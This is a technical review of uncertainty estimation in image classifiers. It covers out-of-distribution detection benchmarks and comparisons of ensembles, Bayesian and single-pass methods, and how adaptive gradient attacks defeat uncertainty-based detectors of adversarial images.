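On CIFAR-10, switching from mutual information to the credal score raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.017 on near-OOD images and 0.024 on far-OOD images. This moved the ensemble from roughly level with DDU to clearly ahead of it. On near-OOD ImageNet images, the credal score raised AUROC by 0.017, while replacing the plain network with the ensemble had raised it by only 0.006.

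Hofman and colleagues also tried two other ways of splitting total uncertainty. In the zero-one version, the epistemic part is zero whenever all members predict the same class, even if their confidence differs widely. This made detection much worse; on house numbers, for instance, SNGP fell from 0.884 to 0.568 because its samples rarely predicted different classes. The Brier version measures disagreement by squared differences between probabilities. Its results were usually close to those of mutual information on CIFAR-10 but lower on ImageNet.

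The choice of version can change which method scores higher. On NINCO, the Laplace approximation scored higher than the deep ensemble when both used mutual information (0.870 to 0.849), but lower when both used the Brier version (0.758 to 0.787). For selective prediction, the three versions gave nearly the same results.

Hofman and colleagues don't specify the plain network's score, but it was probably softmax confidence or softmax entropy. It can't have been mutual information, which is always zero for a single prediction. It also can't have been the largest raw class score, because temperature scaling changed the AUROC. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one constant, which doesn't change how the largest one ranks the images.

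With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how softmax confidence ranks inputs. Suppose one image has raw scores of (2, 0, 0) and another has (5, 4, −5). Their largest probabilities are 0.79 and 0.73, so the second image looks more uncertain. Dividing every raw score by a temperature of 4 changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.54, so the first image now looks more uncertain.

Scaling by this one constant closed more than half the gap between the plain network and the deep ensemble on far-OOD ImageNet images. On near-OOD images, the scaled network slightly outperformed the ensemble. Hofman and colleagues didn't report results for a temperature-scaled ensemble, which might have done even better.

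### How far the probly results can be trusted

Hofman and colleagues generally used the settings from each method's original paper instead of tuning them for these datasets, so the results show how well standard versions work, not the best each method can achieve. For example, dropout switched off half the units, and a lower rate might have damaged the predictions less.

The shared starting weights on ImageNet probably limit the deep ensemble's performance by making its members more alike. They may also affect the variational network, because its prior was centred on them and its initial random variation was very small.

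Training choices can matter more than the method of estimating uncertainty. Label smoothing trains a classifier to spread some of its probability, 10% in this benchmark, over all the classes instead of giving all of it to the correct one. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the plain network's near-OOD AUROC from 0.872 to 0.767, a drop more than three times as large as the gain from using a deep ensemble.

The plain network was also a weak baseline on far-OOD ImageNet images. It averaged 0.78 on iNaturalist and textures, while softmax confidence averaged about 0.90 on the same two datasets in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. This difference is almost three times the ensemble's lead over the plain network, so the ensemble's lead might have been smaller over a better-trained classifier.

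The results also leave out Mahalanobis detectors, energy scores and detectors based on the largest raw class score. These are strong competitors, and all are deterministic and need one pass.

### How much do results vary between training runs?

Three runs are enough to confirm large differences but not small ones. On far-OOD CIFAR-10 images, DDU averaged 0.935 with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs, and the deep ensemble averaged 0.928 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The uncertainty in the difference between these averages is about

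√[(0.004² + 0.003²)/3] ≈ 0.003

The observed difference of 0.007 is about 2.4 times its standard error. With only three runs of each method, a standard test at the 5% level requires a ratio of about 2.8, so the two methods are effectively tied. Even the ensemble's lead over the plain network is uncertain in this column, because the plain network's results varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.014.

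By contrast, this variation is far too small to explain DDU's deficit of 0.096 on near-OOD ImageNet images. But the ImageNet runs all started from the same weights, so their standard deviations don't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated from scratch.

A single run can be very misleading in some settings. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict numbers, such as demand for rental bikes in Seoul. They repeated each experiment 50 times with different training examples and starting weights, and scored the predicted distributions with a standard measure of error. For a single network trained on 100 examples of the bike data, the typical gap between one run's error and the average over all 50 runs was 94% of that average. About 6% of runs came within 10% of the average.

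More data didn't always make the results more stable. On a robotics dataset, results for single networks and deep ensembles varied most at 500 training examples, while Monte Carlo dropout became steadily more stable as the training set grew. The likely cause is the loss function used to train a network to predict its own variance. Changing this loss removed most of the irregularity, while longer training and extra restarts helped only partly.

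This problem probably doesn't affect the probly results. Zhan and colleagues found no such peaks when they repeated the tests on classification, and they didn't measure OOD detection. Their study better supports the general point that variation between runs has to be measured, because the amount can differ greatly between methods and training-set sizes.

### Earlier evidence on single-pass methods

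The probly results are much less favourable to single-pass methods than Gillis and Trappenberg's July 2026 survey is. Gillis and Trappenberg rate a method's OOD detection as high if it is comparable to a deep ensemble's, medium if it is clearly better than softmax confidence, and low if it is near or below softmax confidence.

| Method | Rating in the survey | Result in the probly benchmark |
|---|---|---|
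| DDU | High | Level with the ensemble on CIFAR-10, far below the plain network on near-OOD ImageNet images |
| SNGP | Medium to high | Below the plain network in all four columns |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Medium | Level with the plain network on ImageNet, below it on CIFAR-10 |
| Laplace approximation | Low (last layer only) | Level with the ensemble on ImageNet, slightly below the plain network on CIFAR-10 |

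The two sources disagree partly because Gillis and Trappenberg based their ratings of DDU and SNGP mainly on the papers that introduced those methods. Researchers who propose a method usually tune it carefully and choose tests that suit it, while Hofman and colleagues ran many methods with standard settings. Gillis and Trappenberg advise readers to check such ratings against shared benchmarks such as OpenOOD. The two sources may also cover different versions of the Laplace approximation, since Hofman and colleagues don't specify which layers they applied it to.

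*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022), an older independent test, reported more positive detection results but found a different weakness. It compared DUQ, SNGP, DDU and several other single-pass methods with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and softmax entropy. Some of the other single-pass methods prevent feature collapse without relying on distances between inputs. One trains the network to reconstruct the original image from its features, so the features must keep some information irrelevant to the label.

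Postels and colleagues found that single-pass methods detected OOD images well, including when they extended some of these methods to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. But many of the methods were poorly calibrated when conditions changed gradually, meaning that their uncertainty did not track the network's actual performance well. This sense of calibration is broader than agreement between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

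Good OOD detection doesn't guarantee that a system will decline to answer at the right time. For example, a detector that measured fog would separate foggy street images from clear ones perfectly without using any information about the classifier, but it wouldn't show how thick the fog must get before the classifier starts missing pedestrians. Postels and colleagues also found that, for some methods, the strength of the constraint on the features was only weakly related to OOD detection performance or calibration.

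The belief that deep ensembles are better under changed conditions comes largely from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), which measured accuracy and calibration as images became increasingly corrupted. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, deep ensembles deteriorated most gradually, and dropout generally did worse. The study predates DUQ, SNGP and DDU, so it doesn't compare ensembles with them.

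### Could one larger network replace an ensemble?

Comparing an ensemble with one of its members doesn't show whether the ensemble is the best use of the extra computation, which could instead be used for a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues examined this question in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). Gillis and Trappenberg cite the paper's finding that much of an ensemble's benefit is available with less computation.

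If that is right, part of the apparent benefit of disagreement comes from having a better classifier. The probly benchmark can't settle this because it doesn't include a larger single network that uses as much total computation as the ensemble. Its credal results suggest that disagreement does contain useful information, since a different measure of the same members' predictions improved detection without making any member more accurate. A single larger network has no separate predictions to compare in this way.

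Gillis and Trappenberg also cite work in which the apparent advantage of ensembles shrank once the individual networks were properly calibrated. The improvement from temperature scaling in the probly benchmark is consistent with that finding. A fair test should therefore compare an ensemble with a single temperature-scaled network that uses the same total computation.

### Small training sets favour Bayesian networks, with a caveat

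Bayesian methods should be most useful when data are scarce, because many sets of weights then remain plausible. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this by training networks on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits. They compared an ordinary network with a variational Bayesian network of the same design, from which they drew 500 sets of weights. The networks had to detect unfamiliar images of clothing, Japanese characters, characters from 50 alphabets, and letters in unusual fonts.

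The table gives average AUROC over these four datasets. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's raw class scores are from those of the training images. It also depends on whether the image is close to one class or several. For the Bayesian network, Raina and Schmah first averaged the raw scores over all 500 samples.

| Training images | Plain, softmax entropy | Plain, nearest neighbour | Bayesian, total entropy | Bayesian, mutual information | Bayesian, nearest neighbour |
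|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 500 images and entropy as the score, the Bayesian network detects out-of-distribution inputs far better than the plain network. Switching the plain network's score to nearest neighbours removes nearly all of that advantage. When both networks use nearest neighbours, the Bayesian one still leads by 0.02 to 0.07. Its better detection may come partly from having learned the digits better, since its accuracy with 500 images was 92.6%, compared with 84.2% for the plain network.

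The Bayesian network's advantage was much smaller when both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, average AUROC was 0.905 using the plain network's softmax entropy and 0.912 using the Bayesian network's total entropy. The Bayesian network did best using its largest averaged raw score, which reached 0.926, compared with 0.907 using the plain network's largest raw score.

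Mutual information did far worse than any of these, at 0.69, even though it came from the same Bayesian network. Every sampling method in the probly benchmark used mutual information to detect unfamiliar images. Hofman and colleagues didn't report results with total entropy, so some of the stochastic networks might have done better with it. On the digits, however, the two scores gave similar results, so total entropy isn't always better.

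### The shape of the data can change the ranking

*Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto et al., 2022) offers one explanation for why results differ so much between datasets. It compares six methods: a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, DUQ and SNGP.

On a problem with two input variables and two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ and SNGP were much more sensitive to unfamiliar points than the other four methods. When trained on handwritten digits, all six gave high uncertainty to pictures of clothing, and neither group had a consistent advantage.

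The proposed explanation is that the crescents vary in both available directions, so the training data largely determine the boundary between the classes. Different networks then tend to extend that boundary in similar ways, and agree even about points far from the data. Realistic images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Their training data don't determine how a network should respond to changes in most directions, so separately trained networks can differ there.

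To test this, Penrod and colleagues placed clusters of points along a straight line in a two-dimensional space. The boundaries learned by the members of a deep ensemble now differed greatly away from the line, and the ensemble became uncertain in every direction off it. Dropout, SWAG and the Bayesian network also became uncertain there, but less so, and their results could vary greatly between random starts. The same effect occurs with corner pixels that are black in every training image.

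The explanation is plausible, but it is too optimistic to conclude that uncertainty generally works for detecting out-of-distribution images. Pictures of clothing are easy to distinguish from digits. On SSB-hard, whose images resemble ImageNet's classes much more closely, the ten-member ensemble in the probly benchmark had an AUROC of only 0.717. The ensemble's members may all agree on such images because they lie close to familiar ones.

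Penrod and colleagues also tested adversarial inputs. They assumed an attacker who could see the target network's predictions but not its weights. The attacker trained a deterministic copy of the target, used gradients to find small input changes that fooled the copy, and applied those changes to the target's inputs. All six methods were about equally robust on the crescents but differed considerably on handwritten digits.

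The experiment with points on a line suggests why. When Penrod and colleagues moved points away from the line, a point could cross one ensemble member's boundary while the other members still classified it correctly. DUQ has only one boundary, so it lacked this protection. When they moved points along the line towards another class, every method was similarly vulnerable.

The best score for detecting altered inputs also depended on the data. On the crescents, these inputs lay near the boundary between the classes, so the average entropy of the individual predictions worked better than the disagreement between them. When the data filled only a small part of the space, disagreement generally worked better.

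These attacks were weak, however. The line experiment used random shifts around a chosen distance rather than searching for the most damaging change. In the other experiments, the attacker searched for changes that fooled a copy of the network but did not try to keep the target's uncertainty low.

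## Does uncertainty reveal adversarial inputs?

Under strong attacks, the uncertainty scores of stochastic networks have usually failed to reveal adversarial inputs, and these networks have turned out to be about as easy to fool as deterministic ones. In principle, uncertainty could help because an adversarial change can make a dog photograph unlike any real photograph, even if no person can see the difference. Networks sampled from a posterior agree mainly where they have training data, so they might disagree about the altered picture, and a system could then reject it. Several early studies reported that this works, but most tested attackers who tried to fool the classifier and did not try to keep its uncertainty low, and some contained programming errors that weakened the attacks.

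### Why sampled networks might notice an attack

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that an adversarial change must push a picture out of the small region that realistic photographs occupy, because moving within that region would change what the picture shows.

An adversarially altered dog photograph that the classifier labels "cat" could be far from all real cats in feature space or close to them. To catch the first case, Feinman and colleagues estimated the density of the training cats' features around those of the photograph, which gives a deterministic score. The density can look normal in the second case, so they also measured the variance of the predictions over 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout.

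A simple classifier that combined the two scores detected adversarial handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.926. Across several datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The normal images included some with random noise, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting changed pixels.

One of their experiments also hinted at a weakness. With each step of an attack on a digit, the density score for the correct class fell and the score for the wrong class rose. An attacker who continues after the label has changed may therefore produce an image that looks increasingly like a normal member of the wrong class.

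*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) extended the idea to larger photographs of cats and dogs, and reported that a dropout network's epistemic uncertainty could help detect stronger attacks.

### Why the gradients might cancel

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss L, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

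x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the picture back within the allowed distance ε of the original.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that the gradients these attacks use can cancel out in a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many networks. With unlimited training data, a very wide network has zero loss on all realistic inputs, so any remaining gradient points away from the data. For every such network with a gradient v at some input, another fits the data equally well and has the gradient −v there. If the prior favours neither, the two gradients cancel in the average. This cancellation would also explain why Bayesian relevance maps are more stable under attack.

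For example, suppose a dog photograph is moved a distance t away from the realistic images in some direction. One sampled network gives "dog" a raw score 4 + 8t higher than "cat", and another gives it a raw score 4 − 8t higher. At t = 0, both networks give "dog" a probability of 0.98, and their gradients cancel. At t = 1, the probabilities are about 1.00 and 0.02. Their average is 0.51, so the prediction is still "dog", but the mutual information rises to 0.65 nats. In this ideal case, the attack fails and the networks' disagreement makes it detectable.

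*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves the cancellation for infinitely wide networks, assuming that the data lie in a flat subspace. It also tests the cancellation in finite-width networks, using data along a line in two dimensions. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient pointing off the line was 0.013 for a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and 0.123 for an ordinary network.

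### What a fair attack has to target

A fair test uses an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. For a stochastic network, the attack should target the prediction averaged over random draws, because that is what the user sees. An input that fools a single draw may not fool the average, since the other draws may still be right.

Averaging the gradients of the individual networks isn't the best approach either, as Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attacking Bayes*. If pₜ is the probability that draw t gives to the correct class, the two possible targets are

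average loss = −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ

loss of the average = −ln[(1/T) Σₜ pₜ]

Suppose the correct label is "dog", and one sampled network gives it a probability of 0.98 while another gives it 0.02. The gradient of the average loss weights each network's raw-score gradient by 1 − pₜ, which is 0.02 for the first network and 0.98 for the second, so the attack acts mostly on the network that is already wrong. The gradient of the loss of the average probability uses the weights pₜ(1 − pₜ), which are 0.0196 for both, so the attack also acts on the network that is still right.

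If the system rejects uncertain inputs, the attacker must also keep the uncertainty low. Feng and colleagues built a two-stage attack, PGD+, for this purpose. It takes 40 steps to make the averaged prediction wrong and then 40 steps to reduce the uncertainty, staying within ε of the original image throughout.

The first stage alone can remove much of the uncertainty. If an attack on a cat-and-dog classifier lowers the average probability of the correct class, "dog", to 0.01, the total entropy of the prediction is only 0.056 nats. Mutual information, which measures how much the sampled networks disagree, is one part of the total entropy, so it can't exceed 0.056 nats. With more than two classes, the networks could all give the correct class a low probability and still disagree about which wrong class to predict.

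Randomness increases the computation the attack needs, but only by a constant factor. Feng and colleagues sampled ten networks at each step, so 40 steps took 400 forward and backward passes instead of 40.

### Errors in the early evidence

Feng and colleagues re-examined every earlier paper they knew of that claimed Bayesian neural networks resist or detect attacks, had public code, and had not already been refuted. All the code contained the same mistake. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through the softmax function, but the attack software applied softmax again. With ten classes, a network that is completely certain of the right answer then appears to give it a probability of only 23%. The second softmax makes the classes look more alike, which weakens the attack.

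Smith and Gal's code also left part of the network in training mode, in which it uses statistics from the whole batch of images. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so these statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to. In addition, the code clipped the pixel values of the noisy images to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This made the noisy images nearly identical, and the network was very certain about them. The detector accepted these images and rejected the clean and attacked ones, which made its results look much better than they were.

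After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy. Epistemic uncertainty was no better than total uncertainty. A stronger attack, which started by fooling the network with dropout switched off, reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

The code behind the experiments of Carbone and Bortolussi averaged the gradients instead of attacking the averaged prediction. The networks also produced very large raw scores, which caused numerical overflow and turned many gradients into exact zeros. An attack that receives a zero gradient makes no progress, even if the network is easy to fool. Feng and colleagues rescaled the raw scores while constructing the attacks, then tested the resulting images on the original networks. These are the results for handwritten digits:

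| Network | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Mean-field variational | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Mean-field variational | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The reported accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM. This was a warning sign, because PGD takes many steps and should do at least as much damage as FGSM, which takes one.

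In a third paper, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a penalty during training to make Bayesian networks more robust. They tested it with an attack that targeted one randomly drawn network at a time and used a step size of 10,000, although steps are usually smaller than ε. Correcting the test lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2% on digits with ε = 0.16.

### Why the theory didn't protect real networks

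Feng and colleagues reject the experimental evidence but say they don't dispute the theoretical analysis of the infinite limit. Real networks have finite width and limited data, and their posteriors are approximate, so the gradients cancel only partly.

A small gradient can still be enough for an attack. If averaging reduces the gradient of the raw-score gap to 0.008 for each of a digit's 784 pixels, moving every pixel by 0.3 in the harmful direction still changes the gap by about 784 × 0.3 × 0.008 = 1.9. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that small gradients do not necessarily stop FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

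The theorem also covers only inputs that lie exactly on the data manifold. After its first step, PGD has usually moved off the manifold, where the average gradient need not be zero. An attacker can also start off the manifold by adding slight noise to the photograph. The guarantee also does not cover attacks that use no gradients, as Bortolussi and colleagues point out.

Bortolussi and colleagues report that an HMC network resisted PGD on 86% of digits with ε = 0.1, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. But their attack formula averages the gradients, and PGD did little more damage to the HMC network than FGSM did. They also found that the HMC network did better against ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network. That is better evidence, although tiny or rounded changes in the output could also distort ZOO's estimates. Feng and colleagues tested a range of smaller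 ε values and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. They also cite Arno Blaas's 2021 thesis, which found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and a deterministic one on digits and pictures of clothing.

### Bayesian and deterministic networks under the same attack

Feng and colleagues then ran their own comparison of Bayesian networks trained with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attacker knew the whole model and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.1 for pictures of clothing and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD for a small network on digits and clothing and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

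| Network | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field variational | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Deterministic | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

Without an attack, every network classified more than 92% of images correctly. Under attack, all of them did worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The deterministic network had the highest accuracy on digits and clothing, but by too little to matter in practice.

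Testing only with FGSM, a weaker attack, would have led to a different conclusion, that Bayesian networks are much more robust than deterministic ones. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, the function-space network kept 44% accuracy and the mean-field network 37%, compared with 24% for the deterministic network.

### Can the uncertainty score catch the attacked images?

A network that gives wrong answers under attack could still be safe if it were uncertain about them. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They evaluated total entropy as in selective prediction, rejecting the images with the highest entropy and averaging the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

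Suppose the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly. Accuracy then starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images have been rejected. If accuracy rises linearly, it averages 75% over the first half of the rejections and 100% over the second, for a score of 87.5%. A random detector scores 50%. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first and, by the same reasoning, scores 12.5%.

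Feng and colleagues use these three reference points, but the line isn't straight. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, rejecting 50 attacked ones leaves 100 correct answers out of 150, or 67%, whereas a straight line would give 75%. The exact limits are (1 + ln 2)/2, or about 84.7%, for a perfect detector and (1 − ln 2)/2, or about 15.3%, for the worst one. Some of the scores are therefore closer to the worst possible result than they seem.

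The table gives the scores under PGD+, along with those from a separate test in which PGD altered unfamiliar images.

| Network | Attacked digits | Attacked clothing | Attacked CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar vs digits | Unfamiliar vs clothing | Unfamiliar vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60% | 41% | not tested | 47% | 45% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27% | 29% | 20% | 20% | 21% | 15% |
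| Mean-field variational | 20% | 25% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Function-space variational | 18% | 24% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

On CIFAR-10, the three approximate methods all scored about 20%, so they were usually more certain about attacked photographs than about clean ones. A user who rejected the most uncertain images would mostly have rejected clean ones. Plain PGD, which is designed only to make the answer wrong, was enough to produce scores of 20–23%. As in the cat-and-dog example, making the averaged prediction confidently wrong also lowered its uncertainty.

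HMC is an exception on digits, where its score of 60% is better than random and about 29% of the way from a random detector to a perfect one. Feng and colleagues nevertheless write that all the methods fail and come close to the worst possible score. Since PGD had reduced this network's accuracy to 0.6%, the score reflects some real ability to detect attacked images. The advantage may not extend beyond digits, because HMC scored only 41% on clothing.

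This result doesn't rule out that a more accurate posterior makes attacks easier to detect. However, the HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and nobody knows how a larger one would behave. The attacks also weren't tuned specifically to defeat HMC, so an attacker who targeted it might do better.

Feng and colleagues report detection scores only for the Bayesian networks, so we also can't tell whether deterministic networks do better or worse at this task.

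### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

The last three columns concern OOD detection. Feng and colleagues mixed familiar images with unfamiliar ones, such as CIFAR-10 photographs with images of house numbers, and altered only the unfamiliar images to lower the model's uncertainty about them. House numbers belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so any class the model predicts for one counts as wrong.

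Without an attack, the three approximate methods scored between 78% and 81% on CIFAR-10, not far below the maximum of 84.7%. The attack lowered all three scores to 15%, the worst possible result. The methods assigned lower uncertainty to the altered house numbers than to nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs. HMC did better on the simpler datasets but still scored slightly below random. A good result on an ordinary OOD benchmark therefore doesn't show that a detector will work against an attacker who disguises unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones.

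An attacker can also do the opposite and make familiar images look uncertain. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked the predictive entropy of a small variational network trained on handwritten digits. To raise the entropy of a digit, the attack moves the averaged prediction towards equal probabilities for all ten classes. To lower the entropy of an unfamiliar image, in this case a letter from A to J, it moves the prediction towards certainty.

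Both attacks worked, although raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it. A total change of 0.5, measured as Euclidean distance, made predictions on the digits so uncertain that the network was nearly useless for OOD detection. The same amount of change nearly removed the difference in entropy between unaltered digits and altered letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.018, far less than the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed. However, the network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so larger networks may be harder to manipulate.

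An attack that raises a classifier's uncertainty on familiar images can disable a system even if its answers stay correct. For example, a system that sends uncertain cases to a person would send almost every case.

Arce and colleagues also tested attackers with limited knowledge, using a Bayesian network that predicts a wine's quality from 11 measurements. The attacker altered the measurements to raise the wine's estimated value. An attacker who had the training data but didn't know the network's design did almost as well as one who knew everything. With only a third of the data, the attack was weaker but still worked. Keeping the posterior secret would therefore have given little protection.

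### Why uncertainty often seems to rise under attack

Some of the early reports of rising uncertainty may have been correct. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, FGSM didn't push uncertainty below that of clean images, and rejecting uncertain images improved accuracy. FGSM's single step often leaves an image near the boundary between two classes, where any reasonable network is uncertain. PGD continues past the boundary into a region where the network is confident again. Whether uncertainty rises or falls can therefore depend more on the attack than on the network.

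A report that dropout uncertainty rises under attack means little unless the attacker also tried to keep that uncertainty low. Penrod and colleagues did not include such an attacker in their comparison. Carlini and Wagner did in 2017, and according to Feng and colleagues, they broke the detector of Feinman and colleagues and most other detectors of that time.

Later work still relies on the original idea. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, assume that adversarial images lie far from natural ones and therefore have higher uncertainty. Their method chooses which units to switch off to minimize each image's uncertainty. They expect this to lower uncertainty more for clean images than for attacked ones, which would widen the gap between the two. But the derivation treats the adversarial change as an unknown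 disturbance, not as the choice of an attacker who is also trying to lower the uncertainty.

*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) justifies using density and dropout uncertainty by citing a comparison of ten defences, in which this combination was the most robust. The comparison is probably Carlini and Wagner's study. If so, the two descriptions are compatible, because the most robust of ten defences can still be broken.

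Some studies don't report uncertainty under attack. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) tested a Bayesian ResNet-18 that distinguishes real videos of faces from generated ones. They used a ResNet-18 detector to construct the adversarial videos. Accuracy fell from 90–97% to 0–3% on videos from five generators. They suggest that systems could run extra checks when uncertainty is high, but they don't report whether it was high for the attacked videos. With two classes, an accuracy near zero means that almost every averaged prediction favoured the wrong class. If those predictions were confident, the uncertainty would have been low.

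### Are deterministic detectors any safer?

A deterministic uncertainty score is easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker gets an exact gradient from a single pass. If the detector is distance-based, an attacker can also make a photograph of a dog pass as a cat by moving its features towards the average features of cats, which both changes the predicted class and reduces the Mahalanobis distance. If the features match the average exactly, the distance is zero, which is lower than for almost any real photograph of a cat.

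The one-feature example used for DDU, with cats centred at −2 and dogs at 2, shows the same problem. If an attack moves a clear dog from 2 to 0, its softmax entropy rises from 0.003 to 0.693, which reveals the attack. If the attack continues to −2, the entropy returns to 0.003 and the density to 0.20, the same scores as a clear cat.

Spectral normalisation limits how far a small change can move the features, but the limit can be too loose to help. With ten residual blocks and α = 0.5, the features can move up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as far as the input. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 moves it about 1.7, so the features could move by as much as 100. The actual movement may be much smaller, but spectral normalisation doesn't guarantee that.

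Experiments have found the same vulnerability in several kinds of deterministic detector. Feng and colleagues cite attacks by Zeng and colleagues (2022) that defeated the OOD detection of deep ensembles and of networks that score inputs with radial basis function kernels, as DUQ does. They also cite attacks by Sehwag and colleagues (2019) on detectors based on calibrated or temperature-scaled softmax confidence. Feinman and colleagues' detector also used a deterministic density score. None of these experiments measured how quickly a Mahalanobis detector fails, but there is little reason to expect it to be an exception.

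In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation: Are Dirichlet-based Models Reliable?* (2021), Kopetzki and colleagues attacked both the accuracy of Dirichlet-output networks and their ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. According to Feng and colleagues, the attacks broke the OOD detection. The survey discussed earlier found that attackers needed more computation to defeat prior networks than dropout networks, but a defence that only increases the computation needed for an attack may not remain effective for long.

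### Detection is nearly as hard as correct classification

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that detecting an adversarial picture and identifying what it originally showed are closely related problems if computing time doesn't matter.

Suppose a classifier with a detector handles changes of up to ε. This means that it accepts the original dog photograph and labels it "dog", and that for every altered version within ε, it either rejects the picture or still labels it "dog". We can then build a classifier that needs no detector and always gives the right answer for changes of up to ε/2:

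1. Take the picture that arrives, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
2. Search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The search can't fail, because the original photograph is among them.
3. Return the label of the accepted picture.

The accepted picture may not be the original, but both are within ε/2 of the input, so they are within ε of each other. Within that distance of the original, the detector accepts only correctly labelled pictures. The new classifier therefore fails on no larger a share of photographs than the detector does.

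This classifier would need too much computation for anyone to run. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8/255, it would have to search 9³⁰⁷² images, because each of the 3,072 values could change by up to four steps in either direction. The word "nearly" in the title reflects both the computation required and the halved distance.

The proof still helps us judge claims about detection. If a detector catches almost every attack at 8/255, then an almost perfectly robust classifier exists at 4/255, even if it would be impractically slow. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that claims about detection deserve the same scrutiny as claims about robust classification. In their account, only adversarial training has withstood repeated attacks of the usual strength. Neither random weights nor a distance score provides comparable protection by itself.

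## What makes detection hold up against an attacker?

The defences that have held up best are training the network on attacked inputs, proving a limit on how far its output can move, and averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input. None of these relies on random weights, so they all work with a deterministic network. Bayesian networks can use the same defences, and they need them because their own uncertainty estimates fail against an adaptive attack.

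### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training, which Karunanayake and colleagues count among the most common defences, looks for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has done its worst:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current weights, usually PGD. The outer minimum is a normal training step on the picture the attack produced. If an attack lowers the probability of "dog" for a dog photograph from 0.98 to 0.02, the loss rises from 0.02 to 3.9, and the training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The new weights have new weak points, so the two steps alternate throughout training.

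Projected gradient descent (PGD) only approximates the perturbation that maximizes the loss, so adversarial training with PGD doesn't guarantee robustness to stronger attacks. A network trained against a single-step attack may resist that attack but still be fooled by one that takes more steps.

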